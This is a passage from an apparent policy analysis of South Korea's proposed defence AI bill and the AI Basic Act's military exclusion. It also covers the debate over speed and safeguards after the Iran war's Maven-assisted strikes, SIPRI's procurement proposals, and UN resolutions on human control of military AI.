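The hospital version is the clearest case. Medical devices are on the high-impact list, and a missed fracture can do serious harm. The company must determine whether the product is high-impact before supplying it, tell the hospital that it uses AI, manage the risks, explain the results as far as is technically possible and arrange for human supervision. It can meet many of these duties by complying with the law on digital medical products. The hospital is probably a user without duties, as long as its doctors only receive the product. It could become a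 regulated business if it used the model to offer its own AI service.

At the border, whether the system is high-impact depends on what the officers do with a match. The biometric entry on the list covers criminal investigation and arrest, which includes a search for wanted suspects but not a routine passport check. The routine check might still count as a government decision that affects the public. Chang and colleagues consider the status of biometrics outside criminal investigation unclear. If the system is high-impact, the company has the same duties as for the hospital. The agency could also argue that border control is a national security task and that the whole system is therefore exempt. That would be hard to maintain if the cameras were also used to shorten queues, since they would no longer be used solely for security.

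A border project shows another limit of the Act. Chang and colleagues describe how an upgrade of immigration control at Incheon Airport gave AI developers the facial data of people who had not consented. The harm occurred while the developers were building the system, but the Act's duties for high-impact AI mostly concern products that companies supply to others. Data protection law would therefore be the more useful remedy.

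The army version looks exempt, because finding vehicles for a combat unit is plainly a defence task. If so, the AI Basic Act does not require the company to have a risk plan, keep records or provide human supervision. Only the contract, the defence ministry's directives and the law of war would still apply.

But the company also developed the underlying model for civilian customers. If Article 4(2) requires AI to be both developed and used exclusively for defence, the shared model arguably fails the development requirement. The science ministry's summary mentions only use, which would make the army version exempt. The difference would have little practical effect. Even if the Act applied, the company would not have to do much beyond checking that reconnaissance is not on the high-impact list.

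If the company's risk checks for the hospital show that the shared model becomes overconfident when images are blurred, the company has to deal with the fault in the hospital version. The same fault could make the army version mistake a bus for a military truck, but because of the exclusion, the Act does not require the company to correct it there. Whether the army unit hears about the problem depends on its contract.

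The boundary is also unclear for military hospitals. Under the action plan, the defence ministry is to work with the health ministry on using the forces' medical data and on AI trials, with a plan due by June 2026. An X-ray program for soldiers would be a medical tool owned by the military. The draft decree goes by task, so the sensible reading is that treating a soldier's broken leg is medicine, but an official could argue that keeping troops fit is part of defence. A separate defence AI law would also need to settle such cases. Otherwise, both laws or neither might apply to a supplier's product.

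## What the January 2026 bill would set up

Public sources describe the defence AI bill's three-year plan and three new bodies more clearly than any rules it would impose on military AI. 법무법인 세종 (2026), the law firm Shin & Kim, reprinted the sponsors' statement of reasons in its weekly digest of legislation. The statement has three paragraphs and cites no articles. Press reports on the announcement add the list of institutions and a few quotations. This section relies on these summaries, so the bill may contain rules that they leave out.

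### The sponsors and their reasons

The lead sponsors, Yu Yong-weon and Boo Seung-chan, announced the bill six days after filing it, on the day the Assembly opened its February session. Both entered the Assembly in 2024. Yu had spent decades covering the military for the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, and Boo, a former air force officer, had been the defence ministry's spokesman. In July 2026 Yu hosted a conference on defence AI at the Assembly. ZDNet Korea reported that the keynote speaker was the head of the Korean branch of Shield AI, an American maker of military drones and software.

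In the statement of reasons, the sponsors say they expect AI to change military operations, improve commanders' decisions and help forces predict battlefield conditions. They write that leading countries are building up defence AI to gain a technological advantage. They also point to the legal gap that the AI Basic Act leaves.

The two arguments support rather different bills. The legal gap is a reason for rules, while competition is a reason for money, laboratories and faster purchasing, none of which the AI Basic Act's exclusion prevents. Reports on the announcement differed in the same way. MLex described a law to "govern" military AI, while the agency report in Lokmat Times described one to promote AI in defence research and development. Boo's preference for a framework over regulation and Yu's stated wish to "systematize defence AI as a key capability of national security" both support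 the second description.

### Purpose and definitions

According to its statement of reasons, the bill aims to make the direction of defence AI a national strategy and to create a legal and institutional basis for using that AI safely and responsibly.

Article 1 of the AI Basic Act, as quoted in Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, names the protection of people's "rights and interests" first, followed by quality of life and national competitiveness. The statement from the defence bill's sponsors does not mention anyone's rights. A purpose clause imposes no duties by itself, but officials should keep to it when they write decrees. A reference to rights would help if, for example, a decree had to weigh the accuracy of a surveillance system against the privacy of people living next to a base.

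The sponsors want to cover the life cycle of defence AI, from early research to deployment and what the Lokmat Times report calls "post management". They have not said publicly whether a system counts as defence AI because of what its designer intended, who owns it or what it does, which matters for cases such as the X-ray program in a military hospital. The simplest solution would be to copy the boundary in Article 4(2) of the AI Basic Act, so that the new law automatically covers any system that the Act excludes.

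Even then, part of the gap would probably remain. Article 4(2) excludes AI for both defence and national security, but the bill's title and stated aims concern only defence. Unless the bill defines defence unusually widely, neither law would cover AI that the National Intelligence Service uses for its own work. Kim Yong-min's example in the December 2024 debate was the tracking of lawmakers, which a civilian intelligence service could do as easily as an army.

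### The three-year plan

The clearest duty in the bill would require the government to draw up and implement a basic plan every three years. The summaries do not give the date of the first plan, the minister who would draft it or the subjects it must cover.

The defence AI plan would join at least two existing plans. The national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 lists an AI-based "strong defence nation" as one of its 12 strategic areas, and the plan for defence science and technology runs to 2037. If the first defence AI plan covered 2027 to 2029, the ministry would set targets for 2029 before the government had written its next national plan. A transitional clause could align the two cycles, but the military would then have to wait until 2029 for its first plan or start with a shorter one.

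The bill would require the next government to have a plan for military AI, but that government could replace its predecessor's plan. The switch from Defense Innovation 4.0 to the AX programme would still have been lawful under the bill, provided that the ministry published a new document on time.

The duty to implement the plan is also weak unless somebody measures the results. A bill on industrial safety technology, which other members filed one day earlier, combines a basic plan with designated expert bodies, funding and performance evaluation, according to 법무법인 세종. The defence bill resembles it, which suggests that its sponsors used a standard design for promoting a technology rather than starting from the particular dangers of weapons. A standard design is not a problem in itself, but the public summaries of the defence bill do not mention performance evaluation.

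### The committee

The committee would "deliberate and decide on" the main policies for defence AI, according to the Lokmat Times. South Korean law distinguishes between committees that only advise a minister and those whose decisions are binding. If the Korean text gives this committee binding power, a minister could not simply set its conclusions aside.

The defence minister now coordinates military AI mainly through meetings like the one in November 2025. A minister can stop holding these meetings at any time, but a statutory committee would continue until the Assembly abolished it.

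The committee's usefulness would depend mostly on its place in the government, which the sponsors' public statements don't specify. A committee under the defence minister could settle disputes among the Army, Navy and Air Force, but it would have little authority over the science ministry or the intelligence service. One under the prime minister or the president could bind several ministries. That would make much more sense, because the strongest argument for a statute is that the defence ministry depends on other agencies.

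The new committee would also have to work with the existing Defense Acquisition Program Promotion Committee, which deals with major weapons purchases. In January 2026 the defence ministry proposed a decree that would replace its director-general for force policy on that committee with a new assistant minister. The ministry was creating the post to support the development and use of AI and other advanced technology. The public comment period ended on 26 January, the day before the lawmakers filed their bill, so the ministry was already reorganising its AI work before the bill was filed.

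An Act would need to settle which decision prevails if, for example, the AI committee decided that the forces should not buy targeting software that cannot explain its recommendations, and the acquisition committee then approved such a purchase. It would also need a rule on conflicts of interest, because many outside experts on military AI work for companies that sell it.

### The policy centre and the research institute

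The bill calls for a policy centre, but the centre's tasks are not public. The centre might study foreign military AI, draft the basic plan or write guidance for the services.

The summaries of the defence bill do not show whether the government must set up the centre or only may, and they give no deadline. This could make a large practical difference. Article 11 of the AI Basic Act allows the science minister to designate a policy centre for civilian AI but does not require it, and there was still no such centre in July 2026.

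The bill also calls for a research institute, but the Agency for Defense Development already has one for defence AI. The bill could give that institute its own legal basis or found a second one. Using the existing institute seems more sensible, because it already employs specialists and a broader legal mission could free it from depending on the weapons budget. A second institute would have to recruit from the same small group of people.

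Officials can refuse a funding request that has no legal basis before it reaches the Assembly. In April 2026 the defence ministry wanted to pay cyber specialists an extra allowance from 2027, but the budget ministry insisted on a provision in law before it would put the allowance in its draft budget. The defence ministry asked for a shorter comment period on the change, warning that the allowance would miss the 2027 budget if the change came too late. The case somewhat strengthens the funding argument for the AI bill.

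But the remedy in that case was an amendment to a decree, which the ministry could use because an Act on defence information systems already existed. The same Act might also cover some AI spending. A permanent institute with its own mission is harder to fit under that Act, so the case for a new statute is stronger for the institute than for an allowance or a software trial.

### Research, data and safety

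The bill's stated purposes include promoting research, but the summaries do not specify grants, tax relief or special contracts. Apart from the institute, the sponsors have described no new duty or power for research.

A statute could help developers most with data. The ministry currently relies on its own Directive on the Management and Utilization of Defense Data, which it issued in 2021 (Bae, 2024, *Force Development for Defense Data in the Artificial Intelligence Era*). Unlike a directive, the bill could create an exception to the Acts on military secrets and personal data for approved developers, with conditions on who may see the data and what happens to a model trained on it.

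It is unclear whether the bill includes such an exception. Its absence would be a serious omission in a bill meant to promote development.

The public record gives the bill's safety aims, but not who must test a system, at what stage or against which standard. The statement of reasons refers to "safe and responsible" use, and Boo promised a minimum of principles and accountability. In October 2026 the defence ministry described the bill's purpose as ensuring safety and reliability in development and operation, according to 이.

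The English versions of both sponsors' remarks also speak of using AI "stably". Stability and safety overlap but are different. Software that never crashes and always gives the same answer is stable, but it is still unsafe if it always mistakes a certain type of bus for a missile launcher. The difference could matter when the bill's duties become public, especially if they require only that a system keeps working as its designers intended.

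### The same bodies as in the AI Basic Act, with one missing

The bill's institutions closely resemble those of the AI Basic Act. The table compares the summaries of the bill with the headings of the Act as amended in January 2026 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

| Function | AI Basic Act | Defence AI bill, according to the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Every three years (Article 6) | Every three years |
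| Committee | Presidential council with sectoral committees and rules on recusal (Articles 7 to 10) | Committee that deliberates and decides; other details open |
| Policy work | Policy centre (Article 11) | Policy centre |
| Safety research | Safety institute (Article 12) | None mentioned |
| Technical research | Research institutes (Articles 22-2 and 22-3) | Research institute |
| Training data | Government policy measures (Article 15) | None mentioned |
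| Ethics | Principles and private ethics committees (Articles 27 and 28) | Minimum principles, according to Boo |
| Testing | Support for verification and certification (Article 30) | None mentioned |
| Enforcement | Investigations, penalties and fines (Articles 40, 42 and 43) | None mentioned |

The most important difference from the AI Basic Act is that the defence bill does not set up a safety institute. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* mentions that institute alongside the national "control tower" when introducing the Act. The defence bill's research institute could take on safety work, but an institute that builds a targeting program is poorly placed to judge whether the program is good enough. Its staff will want their project to succeed, and they may miss the same problems in testing that they missed in design.

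The civilian safety institute might do the testing instead. It has experience testing models, and much of that work is the same for civilian and military image recognisers. However, Article 4(2) puts military systems outside the whole Act, so the institute arguably has no mandate to examine them. The defence bill could provide that mandate with a single article allowing the ministry to commission tests from the institute. The institute would also need staff with security clearances.

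The defence version mainly adds a promise to follow systems after delivery. The AI Basic Act imposes duties on businesses but not on those who only use AI. In the military, the user is part of the state, and it trains the operators, installs updates and decides when to fire. A law that covers the life cycle from research to post-deployment management could impose duties on the armed forces themselves. This would be better than simply deleting the exclusion from the AI Basic Act, but the sponsors have not published any such duty.

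### A target-recognition program under the bill

Suppose an army corps wants software that searches drone video for mobile missile launchers and ranks the results for an artillery officer. The officer decides whether to fire, so the software is a decision-support system.

The corps first has to get the Joint Chiefs of Staff to accept the need. Until 1 July 2026, the request, a preliminary study and a check of the requirement were done one after another, but a single procedure has combined them since then. The Ministry of National Defense said in its 26 May notice that this would save time, avoid duplicate work and let planners consider policy, technology and purchasing together. The bill would add the three-year plan to this stage. If the plan made launcher detection a priority, the corps would have a stronger case.

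The planners also have to decide how many mistakes the software may make, and the bill's summaries give no guidance on this. A simple accuracy target would not be enough. For example, the drones might film 10,000 vehicles in a week, ten of them launchers. If the program finds nine of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 vehicles, it classifies about 99% of all vehicles correctly. But the officer receives about 109 alerts, and only nine of them concern a real launcher. A useful requirement would therefore limit missed launchers and false alerts separately, and specify the traffic in which testers must measure them.

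Next, a company needs video to train the program. Today the 2021 directive governs access to military data, and the company can work with some of it at one of the defence AI hubs. The military's archive might contain hundreds of hours of video of its own launchers on summer exercises but almost none of North Korean launchers under snow or camouflage nets. The new policy centre could write guidance on such gaps. No published part of the bill requires the company to record the gaps, or the military to tell the officer who will use the program about them.

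The bill would change little while engineers build the program. They could work at the research institute, with a clearer mission and perhaps a more flexible budget, but the ministry can already pay for this research and set security requirements.

An Act could make the most difference at the testing stage, because the minister can waive any test that rests only on a directive. A presidential decree under the Act could require an independent team to test the software on winter footage, decoys and civilian lorries, and could forbid delivery until it passed. The corps could not then skip the test to save time. The Act would need a clause delegating the power to set such rules. According to the statement of reasons, the sponsors want a basis for "safety management", but it is unclear from the statement whether the bill includes that clause.

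The acquisition committee, with the assistant minister for AI among its members, might then have to approve the purchase. The bill's new committee could set a general policy on what to buy. The public summaries mention no role for it in approving individual systems. Leaving it out of those approvals is probably right, because a national policy committee would be slow and would know too little about a particular product.

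In the field, the program places a vehicle at the top of its list, and the officer has perhaps forty seconds before the vehicle drives under a bridge. The bill's accountability principles ought to apply here. They would need to specify whether the officer must look at the video or may rely on the ranking, and whether the software must record what it showed. They would also need to cover people who made an error more likely, such as the planner who accepted that only one alert in twelve would be a real launcher. American bills and United Nations texts address the decision to use force more directly. The South Korean sponsors have not published their wording.

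A few months later, the enemy starts hiding launchers under the tarpaulins that dairy lorries use. The company retrains the program, which now finds more launchers but also flags more dairy lorries. The bill's stated scope includes managing systems after deployment, so the Act could require the military to test each new version before using it. The action plan calls for updates every six months, and a full test of each one might take too long. A sensible rule would require a short test for small changes and a full one when the program learns to recognise a new type of target, but no such rule is public.

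Years after the corps replaces the program, an investigator might still need the old program's records to find out why a shell hit a milk lorry. Suppliers of high-impact civilian AI must keep records for five years, but the summaries of the defence bill contain no equivalent requirement. If a military deleted its logs along with the old software, the accountability the bill promises would be hard to enforce.

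### Limits, review, reporting, liability and penalties

Regulation usually needs limits on conduct, independent checks on compliance, reports to an elected body, and consequences for violations. The public record does not establish that the defence AI bill includes any of these in a specific form. The bill may still contain some of them, since a three-paragraph statement of reasons could easily leave them out, but some are likelier to be missing than others.

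It is unclear whether the bill would set binding limits on military AI. The published duty to make a plan binds the government but does not restrict what the military may do with AI. The sponsors have not mentioned a banned use or a mandatory human decision. Boo's emphasis on minimum principles makes a long list of prohibitions unlikely, but a framework law could still include a short one. For example, the bill could forbid the use of any targeting system that has not passed a test and leave the details of the test to a decree.

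The summaries don't show that the bill would set up independent review. The new committee is the only body they mention that might do it, and its independence would depend on who appoints the members. Another law from the same period created a stronger arrangement by moving the board that investigates aviation and railway accidents from the land ministry to the prime minister's office on 28 February 2026. As 법무법인 세종 explains, one reason was that the ministry could be an interested party in an accident. This reasoning applies at least as well to the defence ministry, which specifies, buys and uses its own AI. Secrecy makes outside investigation harder, but a small board with security clearances could manage it.

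The bill would not require the ministry to report specific facts about its AI to the Assembly, such as the number of targeting systems in service, how many failed a test and how many serious errors units reported. The National Defense Committee can already question the ministry about AI, and does so at the audit each autumn, but without a reporting duty its members have to know what to ask. The ministry could give the figures to the committee in a closed session, so secrecy is not a good reason to leave out such a clause.

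**The bill probably contains no penalties, though this is not established.** The digest by 법무법인 세종 mentions penalties in its summaries of several other bills, including one that would allow fines of up to twice the offender's gain for stealing suppliers' technology, but not in its entry on the defence AI bill. This is weak evidence, but it fits Boo's description of the bill. Fines would be a poor way to influence the military anyway, since one part of the state would be paying another. Disciplining officers who bypass a required test, and barring companies from contracts if they hide known faults, would probably work better.

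It is unclear how the bill would handle liability. Boo's word "accountability" could cover anything from keeping a record of who approved a strike to paying compensation. Article 29 of the constitution already lets people harmed by an official's unlawful act claim compensation from the state. But it largely bars soldiers from suing the state over injuries suffered on duty, leaving them with the compensation that other laws provide. A conscript injured by a faulty guard robot might therefore get a fixed payment without any court examining the software. For accountability to cover such cases, the bill would have to require an investigation of the accident itself.

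## The arguments over speed and safeguards, February to July 2026

The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, 32 days after lawmakers filed the defence AI bill, and it came up repeatedly in Korean debate about military AI over the following months. Officials and arms makers saw it as a reason to hurry, while critics pointed to a school that American forces hit on the first day of the war.

### What the war on Iran showed

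The American forces used Maven, a decision-support system from the software company Palantir. It analyses images from satellites and drones, identifies possible targets and ranks them for attack. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked them. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, while five teams would have had about seven.

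One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek reported that about 120 children were killed. *‘실수’라며 넘어간 살상, AI 무기 통제 못하면 일상* (Hankyoreh 21, 2026) put the total death toll, including staff, at more than 170. Drawing on British and American press reports, the article traces the error to an old database entry. The building was part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base until 2016 and then became a school, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency never updated its records. An analyst had noticed years earlier that the building looked like a school, but the warning did not reach the people who selected targets. Maven recommended the building from the old data, and the military trusted the recommendation.

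AI's role in this is disputed. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. If a database lists a school as a barracks, software that works as designed can still recommend bombing it, and a planner using the same database without the software might make the same mistake. AI may have made the mistake more likely by increasing the number of targets staff handled in a day, which left less time for each. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell how much that mattered. So Minab is strong evidence for keeping target databases current and passing on analysts' corrections, but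 weaker evidence about AI itself.

Hankyoreh 21 contrasts Minab with a false alarm of 5 October 1960, which it takes from a Korean book on AI in war. An American early-warning system reported hundreds of Soviet missiles with 99.9% certainty. Roy Slemon, a senior officer at the air defence command, asked where the Soviet leader Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York, which made an attack implausible. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Slemon could overrule the system because he had information from outside it and enough time to ask for that information, but an officer who sees only the software's output has neither.

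### What Korean speakers meant by speed

*AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul* (Yoo, 2026) reported that by mid-March the South Korean government felt vindicated in focusing on defence AI and compelled to move faster. Officials suggested that AI could become a deterrent comparable to nuclear weapons. The war on Iran is poor support for that comparison, because Maven helped to find targets but the Americans still needed conventional weapons to destroy them.

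The theme of Yu Yong-weon's conference at the Assembly on 6 July was the country's "golden time" for defence AI, a Korean expression for the short period in which a rescue can still succeed. ZDNet Korea reported that speed was the common theme of the talks, but the speakers meant several things by it.

The keynote speaker, Eugene Choi of Shield AI, was talking about the speed of decisions in combat. Choi argued that the side that first completes its cycle of seeing, deciding and acting will win, and that systems must keep working at machine speed when an enemy jams GPS and cuts communications. Choi also said that AI should help people make faster and safer decisions, not replace them. This is hard to achieve when a system must keep working without contact with its operator.

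Jeon Jae-hyo of Anduril Korea, the local branch of another American arms maker, was more concerned with production. For Jeon, two recent wars showed the need to build many cheap weapons quickly, so that a few get through. Kang Dong-gwan, from the drone business of Hanwha Aerospace, also expected demand for small, expendable drones. Kang's reason for putting AI on them was that a maritime patrol drone may detect thousands or tens of thousands of objects, far more than analysts can examine one by one.

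Kim Min-sung of the software company MakinaRocks wanted a single platform for updating military AI. When an enemy changes tactics, the military has to collect new data, retrain its models, check them and send them back to the field. Cho Kyu-tae, head of the AI laboratory at the arms maker LIG D&A, warned that delay would widen the gap with the world's leading firms. Cho also said that many faults in an AI system only show up in real trials, which are expensive, and asked for institutional support to run them.

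These people all work for companies that could profit from faster purchases. Choi described the sort of autonomy that Shield AI sells, Jeon praised Anduril's own Lattice platform, and Kim's firm would be a natural bidder for the single platform. They may still be right. Cho's point about trials is specific enough to check, and it also supports more testing. The claim that whoever integrates AI first will win would justify almost any purchase and is much harder to test.

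Kwak Ki-ho, who heads the AI institute at the Agency for Defense Development, made a similar case on 21 July. 정 reports that Kwak cited the wars in Iran and Ukraine and called the AI transformation of defence a matter of survival, no longer a choice. Kwak has no product to sell, but the institute could gain from the bill.

A faster purchase does not necessarily bring a faster program. A missile-defence program can take ten years to buy and still react in milliseconds, while an army could buy a slow and unreliable program in a week. The bill could shorten purchases and perhaps updates, but it would do almost nothing to speed up decisions in combat and might limit how fast they are made.

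### Domestic models for the military

Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, set up a task force for defence AI in June 2026, the company's first unit devoted solely to military work. Lee (2026), in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*, reports that Naver wants to provide the whole system: its HyperCLOVA X language model, cloud software and data centres, including small ones for frontline bases, ships and mobile command posts. The small centres would keep the AI running if the network failed. Naver also plans to station engineers with military units, much as Palantir does.

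NC AI is concentrating on robotics. The Agency for Defense Development chose it and Hyundai Rotem, which makes trains and tanks, to develop a battlefield simulator and a modular robot. NC AI will build a "world model", which predicts how physical surroundings will change, so that robots trained in simulation cope better outside it. In March the company presented a lightweight model that nearly matched the success rates of Nvidia's Cosmos on 18 core tasks and needed about a quarter of the graphics processors that the best global models use. Needing fewer processors would be valuable on a ship or in a vehicle, but Lee's article gives no results from military conditions.

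One reason to prefer Korean models is that a foreign supplier may cut off access. Kang Min-koo, a lawyer and former senior judge, argued this in *강민구 변호사 'AI, 그 길을 묻다' 출간* (정, 2026), an interview about Kang's new book. Kang said the United States had begun to treat the most advanced AI as a strategic asset on a par with nuclear weapons, so South Korea needed at least a minimum capability of its own.

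A headquarters that depends on an American company's servers runs a serious risk of being cut off. That risk depends more on who controls the copy in use than on the developer's nationality. No foreign company can switch off the defence ministry's finance chatbot, for instance, because it runs on the ministry's own processors. A Korean developer might still be preferable for other reasons, such as access to the training data or legal responsibility for hidden faults. But these wouldn't make a domestic model more accurate, so it would need the same tests as a foreign one.

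Companies also disagreed about how much the military should buy at once. At a seminar in September, Kim Tae-hyung of Konan Technology said that the military could not wait for a complete system like the one Naver proposes. According to ZDNet Korea, he suggested starting with small missions and gaining experience in the field. That seems the better advice, provided that "small" means a mission in which errors do little harm, because even a program that selects targets for a single artillery battery is very dangerous.

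On 27 July Lee Sang-jik, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, published the column *국방AI 활성화는 어디서 시작해야 할까* ("Where should the promotion of defence AI start?", 2026). Lee begins with a time when governments had better technology than companies and military research gave rise to civilian industries. Lee's examples are the internet, which grew out of a network that the US defence department developed in 1969 because it feared a nuclear attack on its command system, and GPS, which came from work on aiming missiles from submarines.

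Today the technology mostly moves from civilian to military use. Naver developed its language model for civilian customers and now wants to sell it to the military. A policy modelled on the internet's history would fund military laboratories, but South Korea may gain more from teaching its military to choose and test civilian products. Lee's account of GPS also contains a useful example of caution. The United States opened the system to civilians after an airliner was shot down in 1983, but deliberately kept an error of about 100 metres in the civilian signal to prevent misuse. It removed the error in the 2000s. The restriction did not prevent a huge civilian industry from developing later.

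### The critics' case

The clearest objection at Yu's conference came from Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI reliability company ThinkforBL. Park said it could be dangerous to assume that a system is safe just because a commander gives final approval to the AI's recommendations. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Park wanted commanders to see the reasons for a recommendation and the alternatives to it, and auditors to be able to examine the decision afterwards. Park also has a commercial interest, since mandatory checks would create work for companies like ThinkforBL.

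Discussing a United Nations draft on autonomous weapons with Hankyoreh 21 in June, Moon A-young, who heads the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, said one formal press of a button might satisfy a rule that only requires a person to choose the target. Baek Buhm-suk, a law professor at Kyung Hee University, told the magazine that meaningful control lies in the person's judgement rather than in direct operation of the weapon. That judgement requires enough information and time. Baek's test is more useful than a simple demand for a "human in the loop" because testers can measure it, for example by inserting false targets into an exercise and counting how many the officers reject.

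A more radical demand came from abroad in June, when more than 200 organisations and individuals called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* (2026) argues that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks and creates new risks for accountability. The signatories also doubted safeguards that rely on a human in the loop, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

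A halt to AI in the kill chain would rule out much of what the Korean ministry wants from AI, including help for commanders in combat. The halt's weakness is that it treats every use in the chain alike. It would remove software that warns of a school near a target along with software that recommends the target.

Moon and Baek were commenting on the UN draft, not the Korean bill. No Korean civil-society group's statement on the bill became prominent in these months, and it is unclear whether the human rights commission took a position. Lawmakers thus heard detailed requests from companies at a conference held by one of the bill's sponsors, while much of the criticism concerned foreign wars and negotiations in Geneva. This imbalance probably helped the bill's chances, but it also meant less outside pressure for specific safeguards.

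### What SIPRI proposes for buying military AI

PEACEMOMO helped bring a practical set of safeguards into the Korean debate. In June, it and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) issued a Korean edition of *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from February. In it, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that the purchasing process is the best place to turn general principles into requirements. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries paid for the project, so the report is hardly anti-military.

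Ordinary procurement suits aircraft better than AI. The buyer sets the requirements at the start, the supplier works through them in order, and testers examine a finished product that reacts the same way to the same conditions. Developers retrain machine-learning software repeatedly, and testers cannot try every situation it may have to handle. If testers don't understand how the software produced a result, they may also struggle to find the cause of an error.

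Goussac and Boulanin divide procurement into six phases, which often overlap for software. Their proposals fit these phases roughly as follows:

1. Need: the military asks whether it needs AI at all, or whether another method would do the job.
2. Requirements: before inviting bids, it writes down what the system must do in terms that someone can test, such as acceptable error rates.
3. Suppliers: the government publishes its expectations, including the records and tests it will demand, so that companies can design for them from the start.
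4. Selection: the buyer's own specialists, or outside assessors it trusts, check the supplier's claims.
5. Contract and delivery: the contract specifies what the supplier must prove and who is accountable for which failures.
6. Review: as the software changes, it remains clear who decides on each new version.

South Korea also has a legal duty under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which it has joined, to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. It must do this while studying, developing or buying the weapon. The treaty doesn't define "new", so it is unclear when a retrained model needs another check. A decision-support system may not count as a weapon or a method of warfare. The Korean Assembly could settle both questions for its own forces with a short clause.

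Goussac and Boulanin want governments to see these steps as a way of meeting their obligations, not as an extra burden. That is plausible for clear requirements, which save a supplier from redesigning a product later, but less convincing for independent testing, which the report describes as difficult and expensive.

The report's three case studies do not show that speed and safeguards work well together. Ukraine's state platform Brave1 lets military units choose from more than 1,000 products and buy them directly. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public, and Ukraine's digital ministry has said that it does not intend to regulate AI in defence. The American Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon said that its existing ethical rules applied, but it is unclear how it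 could follow them on that schedule. In 2024 Britain introduced a purchasing model that limits equipment projects to five years and digital projects to three. Under this model, Britain fields a basic version early and improves it with experience. The most promising example is the British defence ministry's platform for comparing AI models against its standards, but its trial only began in November 2025.

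The report also warns that close cooperation with suppliers can let industry shape what the military thinks it needs. Naver's plan to station engineers with units would bring this risk. The engineers could fix a fault within hours, but they would also be well placed to recommend more Naver products.

### Where speed and safeguards really conflict

An Act could speed up purchases where existing laws slow them down. Besides opening protected data to developers, it could let the military buy software in stages if the current defence procurement law prevents this. It could also require several ministries to jointly fund trial sites. These sites would meet both Cho's request and Goussac and Boulanin's demand for independent testing, so the two sides could agree on them most easily.

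Other requests from the July conference don't need a new law. The ministry can order cheaper drones within its budget and require different manufacturers' systems to use a common data format. It can also choose a Korean language model if that model does best in a fair comparison.

Several safeguards take work to set up but would delay a strike by no more than a moment. Software can automatically record what it recommended and what the officer saw. A target database can show when somebody last checked an entry. A contract can name the person responsible for approving an update.

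Kang's patrol drone is a good example of how speed and safeguards can seem to conflict when they mostly don't. Say the drone sees 10,000 objects in a day. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 83 hours. If software reduced them to 100 suspicious objects, the analyst could spend two minutes on each and finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. AI would then give people more time for judgement. But nobody would look at the other 9,900 objects, so the analyst should also check a random sample of them. At 30 seconds each, a sample of 200 would take another 100 minutes.

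The time Maven saves could be used to check targets more carefully, but that advantage disappears if commanders use the time to process more targets. The main disagreement about Maven is over how much of that time should go into checking, which faster or better software can't resolve. A commander in the middle of a war has strong reasons to choose more strikes. A minimum standard of review set in peacetime would therefore be more valuable than a general promise of human control, although it would sometimes make the military miss a target.

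Independent testing before deployment also takes time. If a program has to recognise vehicles in snow and the developers deliver it in April, a proper field test may have to wait until winter. Simulation can shorten the delay, but the testers then have to rely on the simulation being realistic. The military could meanwhile use the program in exercises, or for surveillance that does not lead directly to an attack.

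Ukraine accepted more risk because it was already fighting and short of tanks and artillery, while South Korea can still test in peacetime. Supporters of speed could reply that a war with North Korea might start with little warning, so the software has to be in service beforehand. That is a good reason to begin early, but also to test thoroughly, because South Korean forces might have to rely on whatever they had on the first day, without the years at the front that Ukrainians have had to improve their drones.

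## Rules on human control in American bills and United Nations texts, 2024 to 2026

South Korea began promoting principles for military AI abroad almost three years before its lawmakers filed a bill. In February 2023 it co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. It hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in February 2026. The Seoul summit produced a "Blueprint for Action", under which people remain responsible for what military AI does and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. The blueprint is not a treaty and does not legally bind the governments that endorse it.

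### The Korean-Dutch resolution

Since 2024 South Korea and the Netherlands have also led a yearly resolution on military AI in the UN General Assembly. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, calls it the only UN resolution of its kind, which is nearly right, but the Assembly also passed a related one in December 2025. According to a United Nations record, it voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it.

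The Korean-Dutch text has far more support, probably because it requires so little. Its 2025 version, resolution 80/58, mainly provides for discussion. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, was to help run three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva about a report by the Secretary-General, proposals for new norms, and next steps. The resolution does not oblige any state to test a targeting program or keep a person in charge of one. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and do not bind states, even if the vote is unanimous.

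The United States, South Korea's main ally, voted for the first version of South Korea's resolution in 2024 but against the second. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation saw the text as a step towards global governance of the technology, which it did not want. The full Assembly passed the second version on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. North Korea, South Korea's main enemy, also voted no, as did Burundi, Israel and Russia.

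On 30 October 2026, 171 states voted for the third version in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member. The full Assembly votes later, and it is unclear whether it had done so by early December. The figures of 167 and 171 come from different stages, so they don't show that support grew by four states. The new version provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

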